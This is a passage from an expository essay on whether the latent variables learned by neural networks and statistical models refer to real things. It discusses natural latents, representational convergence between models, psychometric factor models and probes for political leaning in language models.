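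The contrast is less sharp than the labels suggest. All the planets orbited the same sun, so two successive positions determine both the force and the whole ellipse. Each network tracks both sets of quantities to some extent, but they differ in which set they encode almost perfectly linearly. The Keplerian network had a worse latent for force but made more accurate long-range predictions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to an ellipse fitted to many points being less sensitive to noise.

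Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that encodes Newton's law would cope better with situations unlike its training data. This is plausible, since the law also applies to objects that don't move in ellipses, but the probes don't test it. They also don't show that the network given two positions would pass Vafa and colleagues' test, which depends on learning new tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that using a probe requires knowing in advance what to look for. Someone who had never heard of force might have examined the same activity and reported only an ellipse.

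These results are good evidence that a latent can track force and that changing the design can determine whether it does, but they are much weaker evidence that force exists. The researchers programmed Newton's law into the simulation. Force would probably be just as useful to a network trained on real planets, even though in Einstein's theory of gravity planets follow curved spacetime without any gravitational force.

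### Variables without familiar names

In all these tests, researchers began with a quantity and searched for it in the network. Chen and colleagues instead began with the network's latent space, using videos of nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a flame. They estimated how many variables each system needed by counting the neighbours within a given radius of each point in that space. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie along a line, quadruples it if they lie on a sheet, and in general multiplies it by $2^d$ if there are $d$ variables.

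The method correctly gave 2 for a single pendulum, 4 for a double pendulum and 6 for a double pendulum with an elastic arm. However, the researchers had rounded the estimates to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs. That is sensible for pendulums, but it adds physics to a method meant to work without any. Nobody knows the right answer for the lava lamp or the flame.

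A second network then compressed the latents to the estimated number of variables, which Chen and colleagues call neural state variables. These differ from the angle and angular velocity that a physicist would choose, so the researchers trained a five-layer network to predict the physical variables from the neural ones, using measured values for 30% of the data. From the single pendulum's two neural state variables, it recovered the angle with an average error of about 6 degrees and the angular velocity with an error of about 43 degrees per second. Two variables extracted from the first network's latents by a standard linear method gave errors of about 20 degrees and 135 degrees per second. The neural state variables therefore jointly track the pendulum's state, though far from perfectly, and again they track velocity less well.

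The variables may refer to something even though they have no familiar names. Chen and colleagues stress that the choice of state variables is never unique, and suggest a pendulum's kinetic and potential energy as an alternative to its angle and angular velocity. (The two energies don't determine which side the pendulum is on or which way it is moving.) A variable that mixes angle and velocity is as much a property of the pendulum as the angle is. The difficulty, as with position and speed, is that other mixtures would have predicted equally well.

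Additional constraints can narrow the choice of variables. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024), a follow-up to this work, required the learned variables to change smoothly over time. The variables then traced orderly paths, whereas without the constraint the state space was highly disorganised. Smoothness is reasonable to expect of a swinging pendulum, but it doesn't single out one set of variables, since many different sets are smooth, including any rotation of a smooth set. A smooth, reversible recoding can turn angle and velocity into quantities nobody has named, but it can't turn two variables into three. So if anything in these latents is a fact about the pendulum itself, it is more likely to be the number of variables than any one of them.

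## Does agreement between models show that their latents are real?

Most of those experiments compared a network with the world, or with a simulator's record of it. For many latents nobody has such a record, but one can still compare networks with each other. Suppose two laboratories train ball models on different clips, and the latents of one turn out to match the latents of the other. It is tempting to argue as follows:

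1. Models that people trained separately have similar latents.
2. The best explanation is that the models describe the same reality.
3. So the latents they share refer to something in that reality.

This resembles the no-miracles argument for scientific realism, the view that successful theories are roughly true even about things nobody can observe. Putnam argued in 1975 that without realism, the success of science would be a miracle. If electrons did not exist, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that calculations about them lead to working radios.

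The philosopher Larry Laudan replied in 1981 with a list of successful theories that we now think are false, including the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric and theories of light that relied on an ether. Realists usually answer that some part of each theory was right, such as Fresnel's equations for reflected light.

The argument from agreement faces the same reply. Nineteenth-century physicists in many countries agreed that there was an ether, having learned from the same experiments and often the same books. Networks could also share a mistake. For example, every network trained on planetary orbits might have a latent for gravitational force, although Einstein's general theory of relativity contains no such force.

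Agreement between models can provide evidence beyond their success, because one model might succeed by luck with odd latents, but two are less likely to hit on the same odd latents. How much evidence it adds depends on how likely the models were to agree anyway. Suppose the chance of agreement is 90% if the shared latent refers to something. If the chance is 80% even without a referent, because the models learned from similar data, then agreement raises a 50% belief in the referent to only 53%. If the chance without a referent is 10%, the belief rises to 90%. The argument therefore depends mostly on its second premise, which in turn depends on what else the models have in common.

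### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training objectives and kinds of data differ. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In the analogy, the training data are the shadows, and the networks gradually recover what casts them. The paper relates this idea to convergent realism, the view that science is getting closer to the truth.

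Two networks may use codes of different lengths, so one can't compare the codes number by number. Huh and colleagues instead compared which inputs each network treats as alike. For every input $i$, they listed its $k$ nearest neighbours among the other inputs, once by the codes of network $A$ and once by those of network $B$. The score is the average share of neighbours that appear on both lists:

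$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

The comparison of a vision model with a language model used captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The vision model's list came from the pictures and the language model's list from the captions.

Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks had more similar representations. Better language models also matched vision models more closely. But when vision models were given pictures and language models were given the captions, the match never scored above about 0.16 out of 1. On average, fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. The paper leaves open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

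The score also can't show that two networks share any particular latent, because rotating a network's codes doesn't change the score. A high score means that two networks arrange the ball's possible states in a similar way.

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, and networks tend to find simple solutions. They also prove a result about an idealised world, which consists of a sequence of separate events. Each type of observation is a one-to-one function of the events, so no two events look the same and no event looks different on different occasions. Certain networks learn by telling observations that occurred close together in time from observations paired at random. Under suitable conditions, the similarity between two of their codes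 comes to equal, up to a constant,

$$K(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur close together. Suppose the ball hitting a wall and the ball reversing each have a probability of 0.1, and they occur together with a probability of 0.05. That is five times what chance would give, so $K = \log 5 \approx 1.6$. A camera and a microphone record the two events in different forms, but the frequencies are the same, so a network trained on the pictures and a network trained on the sounds reach the same $K$.

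This explains how networks with different sensors could converge. It is less informative about what they converge on, because the proof uses only the frequencies of observations. The paper notes that an "event" can be read as a state of the world, or as just a label that indexes observations and has no further physical meaning. If events are only labels, the theorem holds even without a world behind the data.

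Real observations are rarely one-to-one. A picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and no sentence conveys everything about seeing a total eclipse. Consistent with this, Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions improved the match between language and vision models.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks arrive at similar structures but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. It objects, among other things, that representations can't converge to the supposed endpoint because that endpoint isn't a representation. This objection seems answerable, since two maps can become more alike by becoming more accurate, without either turning into the territory. But we would still need a reason to think that the networks are alike because they are accurate.

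### Correcting for chance

Most measures of similarity give even unrelated networks a nonzero score. The nearest-neighbour score expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$, where $k$ is the number of neighbours and $n$ the number of pictures. With ten neighbours and 1,024 pictures, this is about 0.01, so a score of 0.16 is about 16 times the chance level.

Other measures do much worse. A popular one, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities between inputs at once. If two networks independently assign $d$ random numbers to each of $n$ inputs, their CKA score in its usual, uncorrected form is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, that gives 0.33 for codes of 512 numbers and 0.80 for codes of 4,096. Larger networks generally have longer codes, so they can seem to converge even when they have nothing in common.

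Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify this problem and a second one. The second is that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report only the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304.

Their correction is to shuffle which caption goes with which picture and repeat the entire calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles they find a threshold, $\tau$, that unrelated data exceed only about 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

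$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25, and anything below the threshold becomes zero.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, and after the correction they found no systematic increase with model size. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. A comparison of video models with language models gave the same pattern, although smaller video models limited the match. Further tests suggested that networks increasingly match in which inputs they place close together, but not in how close they place them.

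They call this weaker convergence the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one. Two networks with exactly the same geometry would have the same neighbours, but the reverse doesn't follow. If a ball model's position latent stretched out the middle of the box, each position would keep most of its neighbours, but the distances between positions would change. The remaining evidence therefore concerns only which situations networks represent as similar, which is less than a structural realist would want.

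*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the choice of test inputs also affects how similar two networks look, because the codes depend on the inputs as well as the network. If half the test clips showed a ball and half showed an empty box, any two networks that could detect a ball would look somewhat similar, even if they agreed on nothing else.

Other researchers have looked for stronger forms of agreement. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compares the directions between codes instead of their positions. Earlier work translates one network's codes into another's from their geometry alone, without matched examples. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) builds on this by examining whether the same is possible between people's brains. This kind of translation requires the codes to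 form a distinctive pattern. For example, the possible positions of a ball in an empty, symmetrical box look the same in a mirror, so geometry alone could not determine which end of one network's latent corresponds to the left wall.

### Shared reality or shared circumstances

Even genuine agreement between models may arise because their training data reflect the same human interests. Vision models learn from photographs people took of things that interested them, and language models learn from what people wrote about the same things. If both have a latent for cars, that may be because people photograph cars and write about them.

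*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) develops this explanation. "Umwelt" is a term from biology for the part of the world that an animal can perceive and has a use for. A bee's Umwelt includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not the colour red. A network also has an Umwelt, determined by its architecture, data and training objective. On this hypothesis, systems have similar representations to the extent that these constraints overlap, and today's networks resemble each other and human brains because researchers have mostly built them for a human Umwelt.

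The two hypotheses make different predictions about how models differ. According to Bosch and colleagues, if all capable systems approach one best representation, the remaining differences should be errors with no particular pattern and should shrink as models improve. If the Umwelt hypothesis is right, differences should follow differences in sensors, data and goals, and some should persist even in systems that work very well.

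They take most of their evidence from biology. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor, compared with three in humans, and some migratory birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. These differences are plainly not noise. Many image classifiers rely on texture, whereas people rely more on shape. Better performance also doesn't always make a network more like a brain.

This is good evidence against a very strong claim of universality, but it's less clear that anyone makes that claim. Huh and colleagues say that systems with different information can't reach the same representation, and that systems built for a single purpose may not converge. Their prediction is about systems with rich data and many tasks, and a bee has neither. Bosch and colleagues reply that a bee with a larger brain and more data still wouldn't have human representations, which is plausible but untested.

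Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*. They trained world models in five simulated environments, including a maze and an object-pushing task. Each model encoded images with a different existing network, which stayed fixed. The predictor, the part that learned to predict the next code, had the same design in every model. They then compared the predictors' internal activity by nearest neighbours, using one well-performing model as the reference.

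With transformer-based encoders, the predictors mostly became more like the reference during training. This similarity usually fell when the predictor first transformed the codes and then often rose again, so the predictors hadn't simply inherited it from the encoders. In several cases, the researchers could also connect the early layers of one predictor to the later layers of another through a small adapter, and the combination still planned fairly well.

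One model used ResNet, an older image network that isn't a transformer, and its predictor stayed unlike the reference in all five environments. In the maze, it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than three models that closely resembled the reference (72–74%). At least in that environment, similarity followed the type of encoder more than ability, as the Umwelt hypothesis would predict. The ResNet model was generally worse at planning, though, so a defender of the Platonic hypothesis could call it a weak model that hadn't yet converged. The experiment also can't show whether similarities between models come from a shared reality or from shared data, since all the models learned from the same environments.

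The Umwelt hypothesis is compatible with latents referring to real things. Ultraviolet patterns on petals are real even though human vision has no latent for them, so two systems can have completely different latents that all refer. Bosch and colleagues think that a pragmatist view, which judges a world model by its usefulness, fits cognitive science better than realism does, but they don't claim to settle the philosophical question. They also accept that some representations may be universal. Vision, touch and echolocation provide very different information, but all can reveal a solid obstacle.

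Agreement is most informative in that last case. A bat's ears and a person's eyes have little in common, so if both detect an obstacle in the same place, the obstacle is the obvious explanation. Similarly, if a ball model trained on video matched one trained on pressure readings from under the track, that would be better evidence for the ball than a match between two video models.

### One world, several ontologies

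The Platonic hypothesis also assumes that there is one description of the world for models to converge on. Physics gives some reason to doubt this, because it uses different ontologies at different scales, and they are not always easy to reconcile.

For example, ray optics treats light as rays that travel in straight lines, and wave optics treats it as waves. Ray optics predicts infinite brightness along the bright curve that sunlight makes inside a cup. Wave optics predicts a finite brightness there, with fine fringes beside the curve. As the wavelength shrinks toward zero, the fringes get narrower and the peak gets brighter, but the wave pattern never turns smoothly into an ordinary pattern of rays. The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that physicists need concepts from both theories to understand such borderline cases.

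There is also a choice about which details to ignore. For instance, the entropy of a gas depends on how finely one divides up the possible states of its particles, and the particles don't determine that division.

If physics is a patchwork of this kind, today's networks might agree only because their data come from one scale. A network trained on simulations of atoms might have latents with no counterpart in a network trained on photographs. Combining all the data might produce separate descriptions instead of one. The data would also still come from instruments that people designed with theories in mind.

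This is a serious objection to the idea of a single endpoint, but it does little to show that latents don't refer. A ball can be 30 cm from the wall, to the nearest millimetre, even if an atom at its edge has no exact position. A latent for the ball's position could therefore refer to a real feature of the world at the scale of balls. But if the details can be summarised in several ways, we also need to know when systems that use different summaries can still communicate.

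### When two agents can translate

The theorem of Wentworth and Lorell is about exactly this. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a model, $M^A$ and $M^B$, with different latents, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$. They divide what they observe into the same two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and make the same predictions about them:

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid M^A] = P[X_1, X_2 \mid M^B]$$

The theorem uses two conditions on a latent $\Lambda$. The first is mediation, which means that $\Lambda$ accounts for everything the two parts have in common, so that they are independent once we know it:

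$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\; P[X_2 \mid \Lambda]$$

The second is redundancy, which means that either part is enough to work out $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The paper's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, which one can estimate from any sizeable chunk of the gas.

The central result is that a mediating latent determines every redundant latent. In the exact case, suppose Bob's latent mediates and Alice's is redundant. Once we fix the value of Bob's latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But they are also always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal cannot vary. So each value of Bob's latent goes with only one value of Alice's, which means Alice's latent is a function of Bob's.

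If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any mediating latent Bob uses. Conversely, if Alice's latent mediates and is a function of every mediating latent Bob could use, it is natural. Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent, since each trivially mediates. Alice must therefore be able to compute her latent from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents have natural latents, each latent is a function of the other.

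For the ball, let $X_1$ be the first half of a clip and $X_2$ the second half. If the ball moves at a constant speed, several frames from either half are enough to work out its starting position and speed, and given those, the noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other. The pair of position and speed is therefore approximately natural, and so is the pair of their sum and difference. The theorem guarantees that agents who use different pairs can translate between them, but it gives no basis for preferring one pair.

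Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to make concepts that survive a change of theory, which would be a partial answer to Laudan. For example, take each planet's average distance from the sun, $a$, and the time it takes to orbit, $T$. In units of the Earth's distance and the Earth's year, $a^3/T^2$ is 1 for the Earth. For Jupiter, with $a = 5.20$ and $T = 11.86$, it is also 1.00. In Newton's theory this ratio is proportional to the sun's mass, which we can infer from either planet's orbit. If the planets' distances are otherwise unrelated and we ignore their small pulls on each other, the sun's mass accounts for what their orbits have in common. To a very good approximation, this quantity survives in Einstein's theory, where it curves spacetime instead of exerting a force.

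### Two thousand flips of a coin

A coin has an unknown bias, $b$, which is the probability of heads on each flip. Before seeing any flips, Alice considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. If $b$ is near one half, the share of heads in each batch has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

If the first batch has 520 heads and the second has 505, the two estimates of the bias, 0.520 and 0.505, differ by about as much as one would expect by chance. Either batch gives nearly the same value for the bias, so redundancy holds approximately. Mediation holds exactly, because if we know $b$, knowing the first batch doesn't help us predict the second.

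Bob doesn't believe in biases. He predicts each flip with a rule that goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace: after $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the probability that the next flip is heads is

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

This gives the same probability as Alice's model for every possible sequence. After the first batch, Bob needs to remember only the number of heads. If he remembers 520, Alice can translate this into her terms as a bias of 0.52, give or take 0.016.

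To put a number on the error, Wentworth and Lorell use a simpler latent, which is whether a batch contains more heads or more tails. For most coins both batches give the same answer. The exceptions are mainly coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half, which make up about 6% of the possibilities. Averaged over all coins, someone who has seen one batch is left with 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, where a fair coin flip has one bit. In general, the uncertainty about a redundant latent that remains after one learns a mediating latent is at most

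$$\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

where the two terms measure how far mediation and redundancy fail. Here that is $0 + 2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12$ bits, so anyone who knows the bias can almost always name the majority.

The translation doesn't work in reverse, because "mostly heads" is true of coins with biases of both 0.6 and 0.9. The majority is redundant but does not mediate, so it is not a natural latent.

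The bias itself is only roughly natural. Redundancy requires each batch to determine the latent, and no batch determines $b$ exactly. Alice could round it, say, by recording only that it is between 0.6 and 0.7. But then mediation holds less well, because a first batch with 690 heads makes 690 in the second more likely than 610, even if we already know the range. Narrower ranges improve mediation but make it harder to tell which range the coin is in. More flips don't remove this trade-off, since they make it easier to identify the range but also reveal more about where in the range the bias lies.

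### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to assign exactly the same probabilities to what they observe. Its error bound allows for failures of mediation and redundancy but not for differences between the agents' predictions, and even a small difference can matter. No two trained networks make exactly the same predictions, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them.

The models also have to divide the data in the same way. If each part is a single coin flip, the bias is no longer redundant, because one flip reveals very little about it. If each part is a single frame of video, the ball's speed isn't redundant either. Nor is it redundant if the parts are the left and right halves of the screen, since a half without the ball shows only that the ball is elsewhere. Which latents count as natural therefore depends on the division. There may be good reasons to prefer one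 division, such as distance in space or time, but those reasons come from outside the theorem.

A given pair of observations may not have a natural latent. An exact natural latent must be a quantity that each observation determines on its own, and the observations must be independent once we know it. Many pairs are related more loosely. If a ball's path depends partly on gusts of wind, two clips taken a minute apart might share some information about the weather without either being enough to determine it.

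Finally, "is a function of" is a weak notion of translation. Since Alice's latent is redundant, anyone with a complete record of $X_1$ can compute it, even if they have never organised the data that way. Bob might be a network that stores every frame and contains nothing one would call a latent for speed. The function could also be too complicated for a simple probe to find. Wentworth and Lorell offer two intuitions, without proof, for expecting more than this in practice. A natural latent is the smallest latent that mediates, so a system with limited capacity should tend to use it. It is also the largest latent that is redundant, so a system that must cope with missing inputs should track it.

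### From translation to reference

Natural latents do help with the problem of the die, whose entries fitted a model's description exactly as well as the ball's side did. That was possible only because one sensor reading left the ball's side uncertain. If a latent is exactly redundant, one reading leaves no uncertainty about it. Anything that fits the description must then equal $f_1(X_1)$ every time, so a die roll cannot affect its value.

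But different quantities can have the same values, as the positions of the ball and its bright patch do in ordinary clips. Alice's latent could refer to the ball's position and Bob's to the patch's, and each latent would still translate perfectly into the other.

Alice's bias and Bob's count are different quantities, though each can be estimated well from the other. The same was true of the temperature and the particles' average energy in the simple model of a gas. If someone melts the coin after the first batch, the count is still 520, but it is no longer clear that anything has a bias.

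The theorem is also only about the two models and their observations. Two networks trained on the same cartoon can have latents that match perfectly, even though the characters don't exist. If we already know that a latent in one model refers to the ball, a translation between the models is a good start on working out what the matching latent in the other refers to. If we don't know what either latent refers to, the translation shows only that they correspond.

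So agreement is better evidence that the agents' latents refer to something real when the agents could easily have disagreed, as when $X_1$ comes from a camera and $X_2$ from a pressure sensor under the track. If both instruments give the same position, and people have ruled out tricks such as a projector combined with a hidden weight, the latents' remaining possible referents are things that both reflect light and press on the track.

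## Latents that seem to stand for social facts

Models learn latents that seem to stand for social facts, such as that a banknote is money or that a senator is conservative. A camera and a pressure sensor can give the same location for a ball, but no pair of instruments can detect facts like these. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, treats the social world as a domain with its own laws, which concern beliefs, goals and norms. Money, trust, intelligence, depression and political leaning are quite different kinds of things, and whether a latent can refer to one of them depends on what kind of thing it is.

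### Facts that exist because people accept them

In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the philosopher John Searle calls facts about money, marriage and property "institutional facts". They exist because people collectively accept rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a piece of paper printed by a certain bureau (X) counts as money (Y) in the United States (C). Searle contrasts them with brute facts, which need no institution, such as the presence of snow near the summit of Mount Everest.

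Money depends on people's attitudes, but that doesn't make facts about money a matter of opinion. Nobody can increase their bank balance by believing it is larger. A forged note remains a forgery even if it fools everyone who handles it. But people can't all be wrong, at least for long, about whether a type of note is money.

The referent of a "money" latent is hard to find in a picture. On 8 November 2016, the Indian government announced that 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. A network that recognised money in photographs would have given the same output the next morning, because the notes looked the same. Its latent was now wrong about these notes if it referred to legal tender, but still right if it referred to their printed design. Photographs taken before that day could not have distinguished these two referents. A model trained on news reports could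 have followed the change.

Some social facts can exist without people accepting them. The philosopher Amie Thomasson pointed out that an economy can be in recession even if nobody in it has the concept of a recession. Trust is an intermediate case because it is an attitude, so it depends on what the people involved think, but they don't have to agree on a rule about what counts as trust.

### Classifications that change people

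The philosopher Ian Hacking noticed that people, unlike quarks, react to the categories others put them in. A person with a psychiatric diagnosis may read about it, join a support group and begin to act more like the description, or may reject the description and act less like it. Experts then have to revise the description. Hacking called this a looping effect. One of his main examples was multiple personality disorder. Diagnoses were rare until the 1970s and then multiplied, and patients began to report many more personalities than earlier patients had.

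Looping weakens the link between good prediction and independent existence. Suppose a bank charges more interest to customers whom its model considers risky, and higher interest makes default more likely. If the model predicts a default rate of $p$ for some group, let the actual rate be

$$0.04 + 0.6\,p$$

A prediction of 20% leads to a default rate of 16%, and a prediction of 5% leads to a rate of 7%. If the bank keeps retraining the model on the results, its prediction will approach 10%, which leads to a rate of 10%, since $0.04 + 0.6 \times 0.10 = 0.10$. The latent for risk then predicts perfectly. But before the bank began to use the model, the customers had a disposition to default at different rates under different treatment, not a default rate of 10%. A single number can't express that disposition.

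### Three readings of a test score

Psychologists have argued about such questions for over a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed a general intelligence to explain why children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, consider three readings of the latent in such a model:

- On the realist reading, intelligence exists independently of the test, and differences in intelligence cause differences in scores.
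- On the constructivist reading, researchers construct intelligence to organise the scores, and need not suppose that it exists apart from this.
- On the operationalist reading, "intelligence" is only a name for the result of a certain test or calculation.

They argue that only realism fits how psychologists use these models. If a test defines what it measures, two tests with no questions in common must measure different things, yet psychologists use latent variable models partly so that different questions can measure the same thing. Constructivism has trouble accounting for error, because a psychologist who estimates someone's intelligence with a margin of error assumes there is a value the estimate could miss.

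This argument is about what people commit themselves to when they use the models. It doesn't show that intelligence exists, since people can consistently use a model whose assumptions are false. A constructivist could also reply that the margin of error concerns the score the same person would get on a longer test.

Their other main argument is that a model of the differences between people doesn't describe what happens inside any one of them, which limits what a realist may conclude. Faster typists, for instance, usually make fewer mistakes because they are more skilled, but a single typist who speeds up makes more. A latent for skill could explain the differences between typists and still lead to a wrong prediction about what would happen if one of them typed faster. To draw conclusions about individuals, researchers need repeated measurements of the same person. The same caution applies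 to a network trained on one questionnaire from each of a million people.

### Causes and composites

Realism fits some latents better than others. In a reflective model, the latent causes its indicators, the quantities that researchers measure:

$$x_i = \lambda_i\,\theta + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\theta$ might be intelligence, $x_i$ the score on subtest $i$, $\lambda_i$ how strongly that score depends on intelligence, and $\varepsilon_i$ everything else that affects it. In a formative model, the indicators make up the latent:

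$$\eta = \gamma_1 x_1 + \gamma_2 x_2 + \dots + \gamma_k x_k + \zeta$$

The usual example is socioeconomic status, with education, income and occupation as the indicators. Losing a job lowers people's status because a job is part of status. It would be odd to say that their status fell and this made them lose the job. (The term $\zeta$ covers whatever the chosen indicators leave out.)

In the reflective model, indicators correlate because they share a cause. If all the variables are standardised and two subtests have $\lambda$ values of 0.8 and 0.7, their correlation should be 0.56. If they were uncorrelated, something would be wrong with the model. A formative model doesn't require its indicators to correlate, so socioeconomic status would make just as much sense in a country where education and income were uncorrelated.

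Removing one of several thermometers gives a less precise estimate of the same temperature, but removing education from socioeconomic status changes the quantity itself. Suppose a teacher scores 1 for education, −0.5 for income and 0.4 for occupation, while an electrician scores −0.5, 0.8 and 0. With equal weights, the teacher's average is 0.3 and the electrician's is 0.1. Without education, the averages are −0.05 and 0.4, so the electrician ranks higher.

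Researchers can choose the weights in a composite like socioeconomic status, or they can pick the ones that best predict some outcome. A network that learned to predict people's health would probably weight education and income differently from one that learned to predict their votes. Each might have a latent that someone would label "socioeconomic status", and neither would be wrong, but the two latents would stand for different composites. As with total cholesterol, an instruction to raise someone's status could describe several different experiments.

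Depression is harder to classify. Doctors often speak of it as the cause of poor sleep and low mood, which is the reflective view. But the American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, requires at least five symptoms from a list of nine for a diagnosis, which looks more like a composite. Two people can meet the requirement with only one symptom in common.

### The same symptoms without a disorder

Symptoms might also cause each other. Someone who sleeps badly gets tired, someone who is tired can't concentrate, and someone who falls behind at work lies awake worrying. The symptoms would then tend to occur together even without a common cause. Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Network Psychometrics*, show that this account and a common-cause account can fit the same data exactly.

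Let $x_i$ be +1 if a person has symptom $i$ and −1 if not. The network model has no latent:

$$p(x) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(\sum_i \mu_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} a_i a_j\, x_i x_j\Big)$$

The number $\mu_i$ determines how common symptom $i$ is apart from the influence of the others, and $a_i a_j$ is how strongly symptoms $i$ and $j$ reinforce each other. Now let $s = \sum_i a_i x_i$. Since $x_i^2$ is always 1, the second sum equals $\tfrac12 s^2$ minus a constant. A standard integral gives

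$$e^{s^2/2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \int e^{-\theta^2/2}\, e^{s\theta}\, d\theta$$

and putting this into the network model turns it into

$$p(x) \;\propto\; \int e^{-\theta^2/2} \prod_i e^{x_i(\mu_i + a_i\theta)}\, d\theta$$

For any fixed $\theta$ the formula is now a product with one factor per symptom, so the symptoms are independent given $\theta$. The probability of having symptom $i$ is

$$P(x_i = 1 \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(\mu_i + a_i\theta)}}$$

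This is a standard one-factor model for yes-or-no questions, with $\theta$ in the role of depression. Nobody put $\theta$ into the network. It entered as the variable of an integral. (A network whose links aren't all products $a_i a_j$ generally needs more than one such latent, and the distribution of $\theta$ need not be a bell curve.)

With three symptoms (poor sleep, tiredness and poor concentration), every $\mu_i$ at zero and every link at $a_i a_j = \tfrac14 \ln 9 \approx 0.55$, the patterns with all symptoms present or all absent are each nine times as probable as each mixed pattern. Among 2,400 people, we would expect 900 with all three symptoms, 900 with none and 100 with each of the six mixed patterns. The factor model predicts exactly the same numbers, so no survey of these symptoms, however large, would distinguish the two models.

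An intervention could settle whether depression causes all three symptoms or the symptoms reinforce each other. Suppose a treatment cures everyone's poor sleep and has no other direct effect. Before the treatment, 1,200 of the 2,400 people are tired. If depression causes the symptoms and the treatment doesn't change it, 1,200 people will still be tired afterwards. If the symptoms reinforce each other, only 400 people will be tired once the two remaining symptoms settle into a new balance, because having neither is then nine times as probable as each of the other three combinations. In practice the result would be less clear, because sleeping pills can cause drowsiness the next day, which affects tiredness directly, and both accounts could be partly true.

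If the network account is right, $\theta$ is much like the entries made with a die in the earlier light sensor example. Given a person's symptoms, $\theta$ has a normal distribution with mean $s$ and variance 1, so anyone could produce it by weighting the symptoms and adding random noise. A variational autoencoder trained on the survey might well learn such a latent and predict the answers with excellent accuracy, but that would not be evidence of a common cause. The latent could still refer to something, most plausibly the overall state of the symptoms, which is a composite rather than a hidden source. That state may be stable and matter a great deal to the patient. Han van der Maas and colleagues made a similar proposal about intelligence in 2006, suggesting that mental abilities correlate because they help each other develop.

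### Political directions in language models

Several teams have looked for representations of political leanings in the activity of language models. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied three open models with about 7 billion parameters each. They prompted the models to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians, nearly all of them members of the Congress of 2019–21, and recorded the activity of all the attention heads, small components that carry information between words. They trained linear probes to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score from this activity. The score runs from −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative.

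For politicians left out of the training, predictions from the best single head in each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the true scores. Averaging the best 32 heads gave 0.86 to 0.89. With shuffled scores, the correlation was about 0.15. Nonlinear probes did no better than linear ones.

Party membership alone could account for most of this correlation. If the two parties are equally large and their scores don't overlap, a probe that separated the parties but ordered the members of each at random would reach a rank correlation of 0.75. The probes did better than that, so they evidently get some of the order within the parties right.

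Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the scores could also have been in the models' training data, so they applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts for statements from 400 news outlets. The probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.80 with a commercial rating of each outlet's slant, so the models had not simply memorised a list of politicians' scores. When the researchers added multiples of the probes' directions to the models' activity, the models wrote more liberal or more conservative essays. The correlation between the multiple and the essay's slant was 0.61 in one model and about 0.4 in the other two.

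In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. When asked directly for the author's party, the model was right 64.4% of the time. A linear probe on its 18th layer did much better. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, the probe would rank them correctly about 94% of the time.

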